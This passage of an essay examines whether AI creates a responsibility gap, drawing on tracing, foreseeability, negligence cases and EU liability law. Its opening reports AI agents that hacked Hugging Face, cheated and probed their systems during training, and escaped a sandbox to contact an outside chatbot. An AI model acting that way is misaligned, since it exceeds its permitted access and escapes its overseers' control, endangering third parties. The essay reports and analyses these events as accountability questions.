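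Two pieces of evidence could still change this judgement, one of which concerns training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks outsiders should answer after such events, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or came from particular training runs. OpenAI agreed only to a narrower investigation, so Wijk and colleagues could not examine training or the company's response to the early warnings. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during training. If that is right, someone measuring these tendencies at the time could have seen them grow.

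The other piece of evidence may come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its testing and safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But if many of the incidents happened before July, it would be hard to call the attack an outlier.

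The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. In August the company had said that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the allegation is true and this alert counted as severe, OpenAI knew what was happening and could have stopped it, but did not follow its own rule.

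## Whether knowing the general risk is enough for blame

OpenAI's staff could not have predicted which agents would break into Hugging Face, but they had seen enough to expect trouble of that kind. Even if defenders of the responsibility gap are right that nobody can foresee a network's individual failures, the developer may still have known when it released the network that some failures would occur. Whether there is a gap depends on how much that general knowledge counts toward blame.

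### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers call it "tracing" when they explain a person's blame for one act by their blame for an earlier one. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home with slowed reflexes and runs over a pedestrian. He couldn't avoid hitting the pedestrian at that moment, but he could have avoided getting drunk. To be to blame for hitting the pedestrian, Dan must also have been in a position to know where getting drunk might lead, and everyone knows, or should know, that alcohol impairs driving.

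For a deep network, the earlier choice is usually the decision to release it. In a thesis on autonomous systems, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate a task to such a system, even if they later lacked control and knowledge. They deserve blame if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk.

Tracing blame to an earlier choice is harder when that choice lies far from the harm. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many cases that seem to need tracing violate the knowledge condition. In one of his examples, Jeff turns himself into a jerk at 15 because jerks at his school seem to attract girls. Decades later, as a manager, he dismisses a group of long-serving employees with casual cruelty. Jeff seems blameworthy, and if he can no longer help his character, the blame must come from his decision at 15. But no teenager could have foreseen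 those dismissals. Vargas concluded that we must give up tracing, rethink the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

The case resembles training a network, since the developer shapes dispositions whose effects appear much later and in situations nobody pictured. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how we describe it. At 15, he could not have foreseen dismissing those particular people, or perhaps dismissing anyone, but he could have foreseen treating some people badly. They think this is enough, because someone who chooses to be a jerk can be held to account for later acts of that sort without knowing what they will be. *More Trouble with Tracing* objects to their strategy but allows that it may succeed against Vargas's own examples.

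If Fischer and Tognazzini are right, blame requires foreseeing the kind of harm but not the particular instance. Matthias's argument works only if blame requires foreseeing the instance as well.

### Three developers

Suppose three people each run a company that releases a chatbot. Ana knows what kind of failure to expect and how often. Ben knows only that networks have failures nobody has discovered. Chloe tested hers carefully and had no warning.

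Ana knows from testing that her housing chatbot gives a wrong deadline in 1% of replies. She expects 10,000 questions a year, and so about 100 wrong answers. A tenant loses her home because of one of them. Ana could not have known which tenant it would be, but that is no more of an excuse than Dan's not knowing which pedestrian he would hit.

Ana may have a different excuse. If tenants who look up the deadline themselves get it wrong 4% of the time, the chatbot reduces mistakes by 300 a year, and releasing it may have been the right decision. But suppose she could easily have shown the official rules beside each answer, and that this would have cut the errors from 100 to 20. If she knew that and didn't do it, the excuse doesn't cover the 80 errors she could have prevented. Either way, her defence depends on whether the risk was justified, not on the chatbot's unpredictability.

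Ben has read that networks fail in unexpected ways. He tries a few dozen questions, sees no errors and releases his chatbot, which gives the wrong deadline whenever the eviction notice came by email. A day of testing would have revealed the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Holly Smith calls a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. John, who started the treadmill by mistake, would have committed one if he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread.

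Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think that a benighting act makes a person blameworthy only if they knew at the time that it was wrong. Ben may meet this demanding standard, since he knew there could be failures he hadn't looked for and that skipping the tests would leave him ignorant of them. But on Zimmerman's view he is not blameworthy unless he consciously believed, when he skipped the tests, that doing so was wrong.

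If no reasonable test would have found the failure in Ben's case, he would still have been careless, but more care would not have prevented the harm. Similarly, reading the booklet would not have helped John if it didn't mention the button. Ben may deserve blame for taking the risk, but it is much harder to trace the tenant's loss to that choice.

Chloe runs the software company described earlier, which in 2024 trained its chatbot on its own flawed code. Nobody had yet published the finding that this could make a model give dangerous advice on other subjects. Suppose she tested the chatbot on 20,000 realistic questions, many of them unrelated to code, had people check the answers, and found nothing wrong. A customer later follows its advice about sleeping pills and dies.

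Chloe's position depends on the kind of failure. If the chatbot had made an ordinary programming mistake, her case would be much like Ana's, but with a lower error rate. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the error rate could still have been as high as about 1.5 in 10,000 after 20,000 clean tests, and she accepted that risk. But the advice about sleeping pills was a different kind of failure, one she had no particular reason to expect from a programming assistant.

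Failing to foresee a failure that researchers call foreseeable in hindsight doesn't necessarily make someone blameworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports an argument by Daniel Miller that a person can blamelessly fail to foresee something foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses what we do, it should also excuse the consequences. So a person who didn't foresee the failure is blameless for it unless she was at fault for not foreseeing it.

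Some philosophers would hold people responsible even for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who skips the pre-flight checks. The plane crashes, and the airline goes bankrupt, although she had good reason to think its finances were sound. On a simple version of the view, she is responsible for the bankruptcy as well as the crash.

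Chloe's case therefore meets the conditions of premises 2 and 3 and gives the argument for a gap its best support so far. But her excuse covers only the first death. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) describes the business ethicist Daryl Koehn's distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable consequences, and concludes that after a truly unforeseeable harm, responsibility shifts to how the company responds. If Chloe leaves the chatbot running after the first death, she is in Ana's position when the next customer asks.

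### When awareness is too thin

A defender of the gap can object that Ben's knowledge was too general to make him blameworthy. Everyone who introduces a new technology knows that something may go wrong. If that were enough, inventors would be to blame for every accident with their inventions. Fischer and Tognazzini moved from a precise description of the harm to a broader one, but a description can become so broad that it is uninformative.

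Philosophers who think it is enough to foresee the kind of harm must say how broadly that kind can be described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether foreseeing "causing something bad" would be enough. It adds that most accounts require a person to foresee an increased likelihood of the harm. Knowing only that a harm has some probability gives no reason to take a precaution, since almost any act, even staying in bed, might lead to harm.

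The objection succeeds against anyone who wants to blame Chloe. No amount of care can remove the possibility of unknown failures. If that possibility alone were enough for blame, she would be as blameworthy as Ben despite her 20,000 questions.

The argument works less well as a defence of Ben. A drug company may know only that its new medicine could have unknown side effects, but we would still blame the company for selling it without trials. That knowledge is enough reason to look for the side effects, starting with a small group of patients. A developer likewise has reason to test a new network and release it to a few people first. Ben's vague awareness of risk supports blaming him for failing to take these steps, and for harms they would have prevented.

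Most developers today also know more than Ben does. They can look for several documented kinds of failure listed by the Blog of the APA, including poor performance on data unlike the training data, fluent but made-up output, bias inherited from the training data, and changes in how people behave once they rely on a machine.

Knowing that cars crash is a good reason to fit brakes and seat belts, and a manufacturer who left them out could not excuse itself by saying it hadn't foreseen the particular crash. So even if, as the defender may reply, "the model will make things up" is only a little more specific than "cars crash", knowing it can be enough for blame. A sensible requirement is that the foreseen kind of harm be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. Foreseeing that a model will give wrong deadlines easily meets this requirement, since someone can check deadlines against the law. Foreseeing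 only that "something bad" will happen suggests just general precautions, such as testing and a gradual release, so a developer who has taken them has done what it should have, given what it knew.

### Blame for the risk and blame for the harm

If Ben had a competitor who was just as careless but whose chatbot happened never to harm anyone, most of us would be angrier with Ben. Whether he would deserve more blame is an old dispute about luck, and the answer affects what a responsibility gap could be.

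Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* discusses two philosophers who think we can do without tracing. Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of people like Dan. Andrew Khoury argues that nobody can be responsible for the consequences of their actions. On Khoury's view, Dan deserves no more blame than a drunk driver who gets home safely, and Ben deserves no more than his competitor.

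Oimann and Tollon report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Johannes Himmelreich argues a commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes but still control the risk of it. He thinks this is enough to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who defend the gap, look for control over what the weapon does, and Roff thinks that programmers would also need a certain degree of knowledge that the wrongful act would occur to be responsible.

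The claim that there is a responsibility gap for developers like Ana and Ben faces a problem whether or not blame for a risk extends to the resulting harm. If it does, we can blame them for the tenant's loss whenever the risk was unjustified and the harm was of a kind they foresaw or should have foreseen. If it never does, then nobody is to blame for the pedestrian's death either, only for drinking and driving, so networks have not created a special problem. A defender of the gap would have to show that blame extends to harms when a person drives a car but not when a person releases a network.

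*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, reports that Köhler and colleagues think negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. It also describes an experiment in which 520 people read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In some versions, the system met two requirements proposed by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It responded to the considerations that the people involved thought decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects.

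When the system failed these requirements, participants held the IT staff who had designed it and the board that had commissioned it more responsible. Their ratings of the nurse who operated it, and of the system itself, hardly changed. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The researchers varied both requirements together, so we can't tell which mattered. Participants apparently did not treat poor understanding of the system as an excuse for the people who chose it. Popular opinion could be mistaken, but it doesn't support the idea that ignorance higher up removes blame.

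### Blame for everything or for nothing

These judgements about Ana, Ben and Chloe assume that we can tell foreseeable failures from unforeseeable ones. In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) deny that we can do this for neural networks. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches an email containing a child's positive HIV test result. The parents never see it, and the child dies untreated.

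Their argument starts from five facts about networks:

1. Training begins with random parameters.
2. It adjusts them using randomly chosen batches of data.
3. It does not arrive at the global optimum, which is the best possible set of parameters.
4. For some networks, the number of local optima, settings that no small change would improve, grows exponentially with the number of parameters.
5. The data that the network meets in use are open-ended and change over time.

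A trained network is one of perhaps billions that training could have produced, and it is too complex for anyone to understand. Søgaard and Stamatiou conclude that all its predictions are unforeseeable "in a deep sense". They call an event foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable under the circumstances.

This leads to what Søgaard and Stamatiou call the All-or-Nothing Assumption. They find no principled way to hold a developer responsible for some predictions and not others. Negligence covers only foreseeable harms, so if no prediction is foreseeable, the developer is responsible for none of them. However, developers may profit from everything their network gets right, which suggests they should answer for everything it gets wrong.

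Søgaard and Stamatiou illustrate the importance of foresight with a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, creates a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will bring about a certain event thirty years later. Søgaard and Stamatiou think Diana is to blame for the event. They then turn her into an ordinary programmer who trains a network with 80 billion parameters, hoping it will one day cause the event. She can't work out what the network will do, so her responsibility is an open question even though she wanted the outcome.

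Søgaard and Stamatiou finally argue that people are in the same position as networks. Genes vary at random, we have our experiences in an unpredictable order, nothing suggests that we develop into the best possible version of ourselves, and our surroundings keep changing. If we can't separate the foreseeable consequences of our own actions from the unforeseeable ones either, then blaming developers is no harder than blaming anybody else. They conclude that technology has not created a responsibility gap. They admit that this leaves two unpleasant options, since full responsibility would scare off developers and no responsibility would scare off users.

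The argument fails because the five facts don't show that foreseeable predictions are indistinguishable from unforeseeable ones. The first four facts describe how the network got its parameters. A potter can't predict how a glaze will crack in the kiln, but she can look at the pot before she sells it. Likewise, a developer can test a finished network without knowing why training produced that one rather than another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks from different random starting points, and all of them scored within a fraction of a percentage point of each other on ordinary photographs. The fifth fact is more serious, because it can make old test results misleading, but a developer can repeat the tests.

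Known failure rates also let us draw the distinction using Søgaard and Stamatiou's own definition. The probability that a particular reply from Ana's chatbot is wrong is 1%, so nobody would call that highly probable. If errors are independent, the probability that at least one of next year's 10,000 replies is wrong is

1 − 0.99^10,000,

which differs from 1 by about 2 parts in 10⁴⁴. The first event is unforeseeable and the second is as foreseeable as anything can be. Søgaard and Stamatiou could answer that blame concerns the particular reply that harmed someone. But that is Matthias's premise again, and it would excuse the man with the revolver, whose victim had only a one-in-six chance of dying.

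They come close to conceding the point. They write that people can test and improve estimates of the risks that machines pose, and later that whether a consequence was foreseeable may be "an empirical, case-by-case question". If Diana the programmer wanted her spam filter to lose medical results, she could run such a test by sending it a thousand of them and counting how many it caught.

The comparison with people also counts against the argument. We distinguish between a driver who hits a child while reading a text message and one who hits a child running out from behind a parked van. If the five facts ruled out this distinction, most people would sooner doubt the inference than give up the distinction.

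As an alternative to blame, Søgaard and Stamatiou consider a pragmatic notion, p-responsibility. A person is p-responsible for an event if restraining them is the most effective way to prevent it, whether or not they deserve blame. We would stop a school shooter even if a brain tumour had caused his violence, and we can take a harmful spam filter off the market without deciding who is at fault. Søgaard and Stamatiou doubt that p-responsibility helps to choose between developers, because nobody can know in advance whose network will turn out badly. But a developer who tests is less likely to release a harmful network than one who doesn't, so a regulator would have some reason to treat Ben differently from Chloe.

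Their argument holds only for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. No test can measure how often these occur, and a developer cannot sort them in advance.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener argues that the customer's family is entitled to an explanation from Chloe even if she did nothing wrong. On his account of responsibility, strict moral answerability, a person has a duty to explain and justify their conduct if they caused or contributed to a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, whether or not they were careless. His main example is the blameless lorry driver mentioned earlier, who would add disrespect to the injury if he dismissed the accident as bad luck.

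He bases the duty on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to face the family.

With AI, many people can meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do, so both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Kiener therefore describes the problem as an abundance of responsibility. There may be too many people to hold them all answerable, and it would be unjust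 to pick a few arbitrarily. One solution is for somebody to volunteer to answer, which makes it fair for others to direct their demands to that person.

Kiener's view seems to depend on foreseeing the kind of harm. It doesn't depend on foreseeing the particular accident, which he stipulates the driver could not have done. The obligation concerns specific types of harm, such as hitting pedestrians, and the risks normally associated with an activity. Nobody could have an obligation to guard against a type of harm that nobody had thought of. Chloe clearly had to guard against bad code, but it is less clear that in 2024 she had to guard against a programming assistant recommending overdoses. If we described the type more broadly, as harmful advice, she would be answerable. Kiener rules out the broadest description by saying that the obligation is not simply to avoid causing harm, but he doesn't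 say how broad a type may be. The defender of the gap raised the same difficulty about thin awareness.

Kiener acknowledges that answerability also does not settle whether someone is to blame, because their answer may reveal a fault. Ana would have to explain why she accepted 100 wrong answers a year, and Ben would have to admit that he hardly looked. Chloe could truthfully say that she had looked carefully and found nothing, and that she was sorry. Kiener challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain what else we would need from someone in her position. They might answer that a family can believe her whole explanation and still feel that somebody ought to deserve blame for the death.

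## How courts and statutes treat unforeseeable AI behaviour

The customer's family could also sue Chloe's company. A court would then decide whether the company must pay, which is a different question from whether Chloe deserves blame. How much her lack of foresight matters depends on the kind of claim.

### Negligence and the unexpected

Negligence is the usual claim against someone who causes harm through carelessness. Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm resulting in damages. Courts use foreseeability mostly to limit the causation requirement, so that people aren't liable for consequences that no reasonable person would have expected.

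The standard case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Two railway guards helped a man board a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. The court ruled against her by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards may have been careless with the parcel, but nothing about it suggested a danger to a woman standing so far away.

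Cardozo added that a defendant need not have foreseen the particular way in which an accident would happen, if a prudent person would have seen that an accident was possible. A developer whose network does something bizarre may therefore still be liable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an unattended manhole, and a boy knocked one into the hole. It exploded and burned him badly. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but they ruled for the boy because anyone could have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child.

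Matthias's premise that responsibility requires foresight of the particular error therefore does not hold in negligence law. A developer like Ana only has to foresee that a wrong deadline will harm a tenant who relies on it. *Palsgraf* would protect the developer against less foreseeable claims, such as one from a cyclist run over by the evicted tenant's removal van.

Courts also use probabilities to decide whether someone was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that omitting a precaution is careless if

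B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a yearly check of the chatbot's deadlines costs $5,000, and without it there is a 40% chance that a tenant will suffer a loss of $30,000. The expected loss is $12,000, so skipping the check is careless. Courts rarely apply the formula this mechanically, but it shows that the law can work with a failure rate, which developers can often estimate.

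### Intent, causation and the black box

Opacity causes more trouble for legal rules that depend on what a person intended or knew. In 2018 the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that the law's tests of intent and causation fail for black-box systems. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite him for the claim that opacity makes foreseeability and causation difficult to establish. Rather than leave victims without a remedy, Bathaee proposed relaxing the tests when a system is opaque or acts without supervision, and keeping them when people supervise it or can see how it works.

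In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Some forms of liability for another's infringement require knowledge of it or the ability to supervise it, and the user had neither. The agents cannot be defendants because the law treats them as property. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine what goal the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use the findings as evidence about the people who built and deployed it.

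Bathaee is right about rules that require intent. If a letting agency's network has learned to reject applicants of a certain race without anyone at the agency knowing, nobody there has discriminated deliberately. But the same is true of any unintended harm, which the law often deals with through rules that don't require intent. American housing law, for instance, can prohibit a practice because of its discriminatory effects.

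His claim about causation is weaker. The tenant has to show that the chatbot gave her the wrong date and that she missed the deadline because of it. She does not have to show which parameters produced the date, just as someone who gets food poisoning in a restaurant does not have to identify the bacterium's genes. Causation is harder to prove when the parties dispute whether a particular flaw in the network made any difference, as they might when a sepsis alarm misses a patient whom doctors might have missed anyway.

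### Foreseeable as a class

According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior answers the foreseeability problem by arguing that courts can describe the danger more generally, because AI systems' failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class even if the specific instances are not. Fischer and Tognazzini answered Vargas in much the same way.

Yao accepts that a general description of the foreseeable risk can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't determine how to divide fault among several people. In one of his cases, taken from the *New York Times*, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Everyone involved could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, so the general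 description does not distinguish the user from the developer.

Yao would divide the fault using the agent's log, the record of its instructions, messages and actions. If the developer let the agent make expensive commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, the developer is the more likely defendant. If the user knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, the user shares the fault. Since the developer usually controls the log, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against the developer when the log is missing or incomplete.

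The objection shows that Lior's argument is incomplete, but it gives little support to a responsibility gap. Someone can still be at fault when it is uncertain whether the user's share is 20% or 60%. Yao also claims that foreseeability becomes a legal fiction if neither party can foresee "the specific mechanism of harm", but Cardozo had already said that they don't need to foresee it.

### Who has a reason to look

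Rane's foreseeability paradox is that the people best placed to foresee a system's failures have the least incentive to do so. Users can't anticipate the failures, partly because they expect a machine that talks like a person to understand the world like one. Developers could anticipate many of them, but testing takes time and money, and a developer that finds a flaw must repair it or risk having the test result used against it in court. Negligence law reduces the incentive to avoid testing because it covers what the developer should have known. But an injured person may need the developer's data to prove what a test would have revealed.

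Rane proposes changing the presumptions that regulators and courts use. A legal presumption is a claim that a court accepts until someone produces enough evidence against it. Regulators would assume that users will mistakenly credit AI systems with human qualities, and that developers need incentives to test their systems and share the results. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could well harm people.

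A developer could rebut the presumptions with published analyses of how its system behaves, independent tests on realistic uses, data and code that others can check, and a new review whenever someone puts the system to a new use. For example, the law doesn't generally protect people from discrimination by postcode, so the maker of a hiring program currently has little reason to check whether it rejects everyone from a certain postcode. Under Rane's scheme, the maker would have to show that it had checked.

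The presumption of unpredictability reverses the argument for the responsibility gap. Rane calls AI behaviour "foreseeably unforeseeable" and treats this as a reason to demand more from developers. However, the presumption against using AI in dangerous settings is too broad. It would put the burden of proof on the maker of an emergency braking system even though the car may be more dangerous without it.

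Rane also suggests that companies that publish their systems' dangers should bear less responsibility for later accidents, because they have made those accidents more foreseeable to others. This is fair to a hospital that reads the published information before buying a diagnostic program. But pedestrians have not read it, so Rane requires a company that wants to shift responsibility to them to show that it gave them enough warning, perhaps by marking its cars as self-driving.

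She exaggerates how little developers disclose. She writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reveal no tests of how their systems could go wrong, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on such tests with their major models. The stronger complaint is that developers choose what to test and report, and her demand for independent testing addresses this.

### What defendants have argued

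In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known American case, Tesla's main reported defence was the driver's conduct, not the unpredictability of its software. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. Rane reports that Tesla argued McGee should have been paying attention and stepped in.

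On 1 August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence-side law firm, describes the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Rane says the jury found Tesla's attempt to shift the blame unconvincing, but this is only partly right, since the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to McGee, the driver.

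The verdict makes sense if Tesla could have foreseen drivers like him. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video with the caption that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A company that advertises its cars this way can expect some drivers to stop watching the road, as Uber could with its operators.

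Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026, with the appeal still pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

Lawyers who relied on ChatGPT have come closer to arguing that they could not have foreseen its behaviour. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that lawyers in early cases like this often said they did not know the software could fabricate anything, or had mistaken it for a legal database. The judge in *Mata* imposed sanctions mainly because the lawyers kept vouching for the decisions after the court questioned them. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court imposed no sanctions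 because it did not find bad faith.

The excuse has weakened since then. In 2024 the American Bar Association and several state authorities told lawyers to understand the limits of such tools before using them. Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is foreseeable because a calculable mechanism inside the network can produce it. Their calculation uses a drastically simplified model with one small component, so it is little help in predicting when a real chatbot will invent a case. But a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases already has reason enough to look up each citation.

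Other defendants have argued that the machine acted independently. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The tenant with the wrong deadline could bring a similar claim against the housing charity.

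California has since restricted this argument by statute. According to Yao, AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from citing its autonomy alone as a defence. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, which is the best argument for a careful developer like Chloe.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if no one was careless. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a recital in the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

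A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assessing this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software they still control, for instance through updates. The maker of Matthias's elevator therefore could not excuse a dangerous fault by saying that the elevator had learned the behaviour on its own.

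The executive who missed her meeting would still get nothing under the directive, because it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. The tenant who loses her home probably falls outside it too, unless the eviction makes her ill. Both would need a different kind of claim.

Suppose that in 2027 a company sells an app that examines photographs of moles. It catches 95% of melanomas overall but only 60% of those on dark skin, because few of its training photographs showed dark skin. The company has never measured the difference. The app tells Nadia that her mole is harmless. She doesn't see a doctor for a year, and by then the cancer has spread.

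Nadia has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She can't inspect the network, and the company's experts can't explain its answer. She first presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the photograph, the app's reply and a doctor's opinion that the melanoma was visible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.

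Even if the company hands over its parameters and test results, Nadia may still be unable to prove her case. The directive requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that they are likely. She might do this by having an expert run the app on 200 photographs of melanomas on dark skin and count how many it misses. The company can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that her photograph was too blurred for any system to use.

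The company could still argue that the defect was undiscoverable. It would have to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that it didn't know, or that its competitors don't test for this either, would not be enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard for a similar defence in the directive's predecessor is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Developers have known for years that networks can fail for groups scarce in their training data, and 200 photographs would have revealed the problem, so Nadia should win.

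This defence is the closest the directive comes to accepting Matthias's argument, but it is much narrower. The company has to prove that no one could have discovered the defect, and showing that no one could have predicted Nadia's case is not enough. The defence fails if testing would have revealed the defect, however opaque the system is. On a literal reading, it may fail even if the only test that would have revealed the defect was ruinously expensive, because the defect was still discoverable.

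The defence would succeed for a kind of failure that scientists did not yet know about, as in Chloe's case. Even then, it also depends on what was known while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A company that keeps updating its app after researchers publish the flaw will probably lose the defence for later injuries. The directive also lets member states remove the defence in some circumstances.

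Fault-based claims over AI still depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable risks before any harm occurs. These include the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the system's purpose but that human behaviour can be expected to produce. A driver taking his eyes off the road is an obvious example, and common jailbreaks are probably another. Breaking the Act's rules can also help a claimant under the EU's Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows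 that it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a third party, such as a malicious user, also contributed to the harm.

### Paying for harm and deserving blame

A court can order a company to pay someone harmed by its product without finding that anyone at the company did anything wrong. Lawyers defend this by arguing that the company profits from the product, can spread the cost among its customers and is best placed to make the product safer. None of these reasons depends on whether anybody foresaw the harm.

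Punishment does need some fault. In *Benavides*, the jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, or $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Whether or not that is true of Tesla, it is the right sort of objection to punitive damages. If a company could not have foreseen a danger, that would be a strong reason not to punish it, but a much weaker reason to deny the victims compensation.

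Compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose strict or no-fault schemes for cases where nobody can trace what the human and the machine each contributed. Yao notes that insurers already sell cover for AI liability, but warns that insurance determines only who pays. Insurance may also make developers less careful if premiums don't depend on how careful they are.

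The law can therefore compensate people for some unforeseeable harms, but not all. If Chloe's company sold its chatbot under the new directive and proved that nobody could have discovered the flaw, the customer's family would lose their claim under the directive, and a negligence claim would probably fail too. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover because nobody is liable. Such a scheme could cover the family's financial losses without proof that Chloe was at fault.
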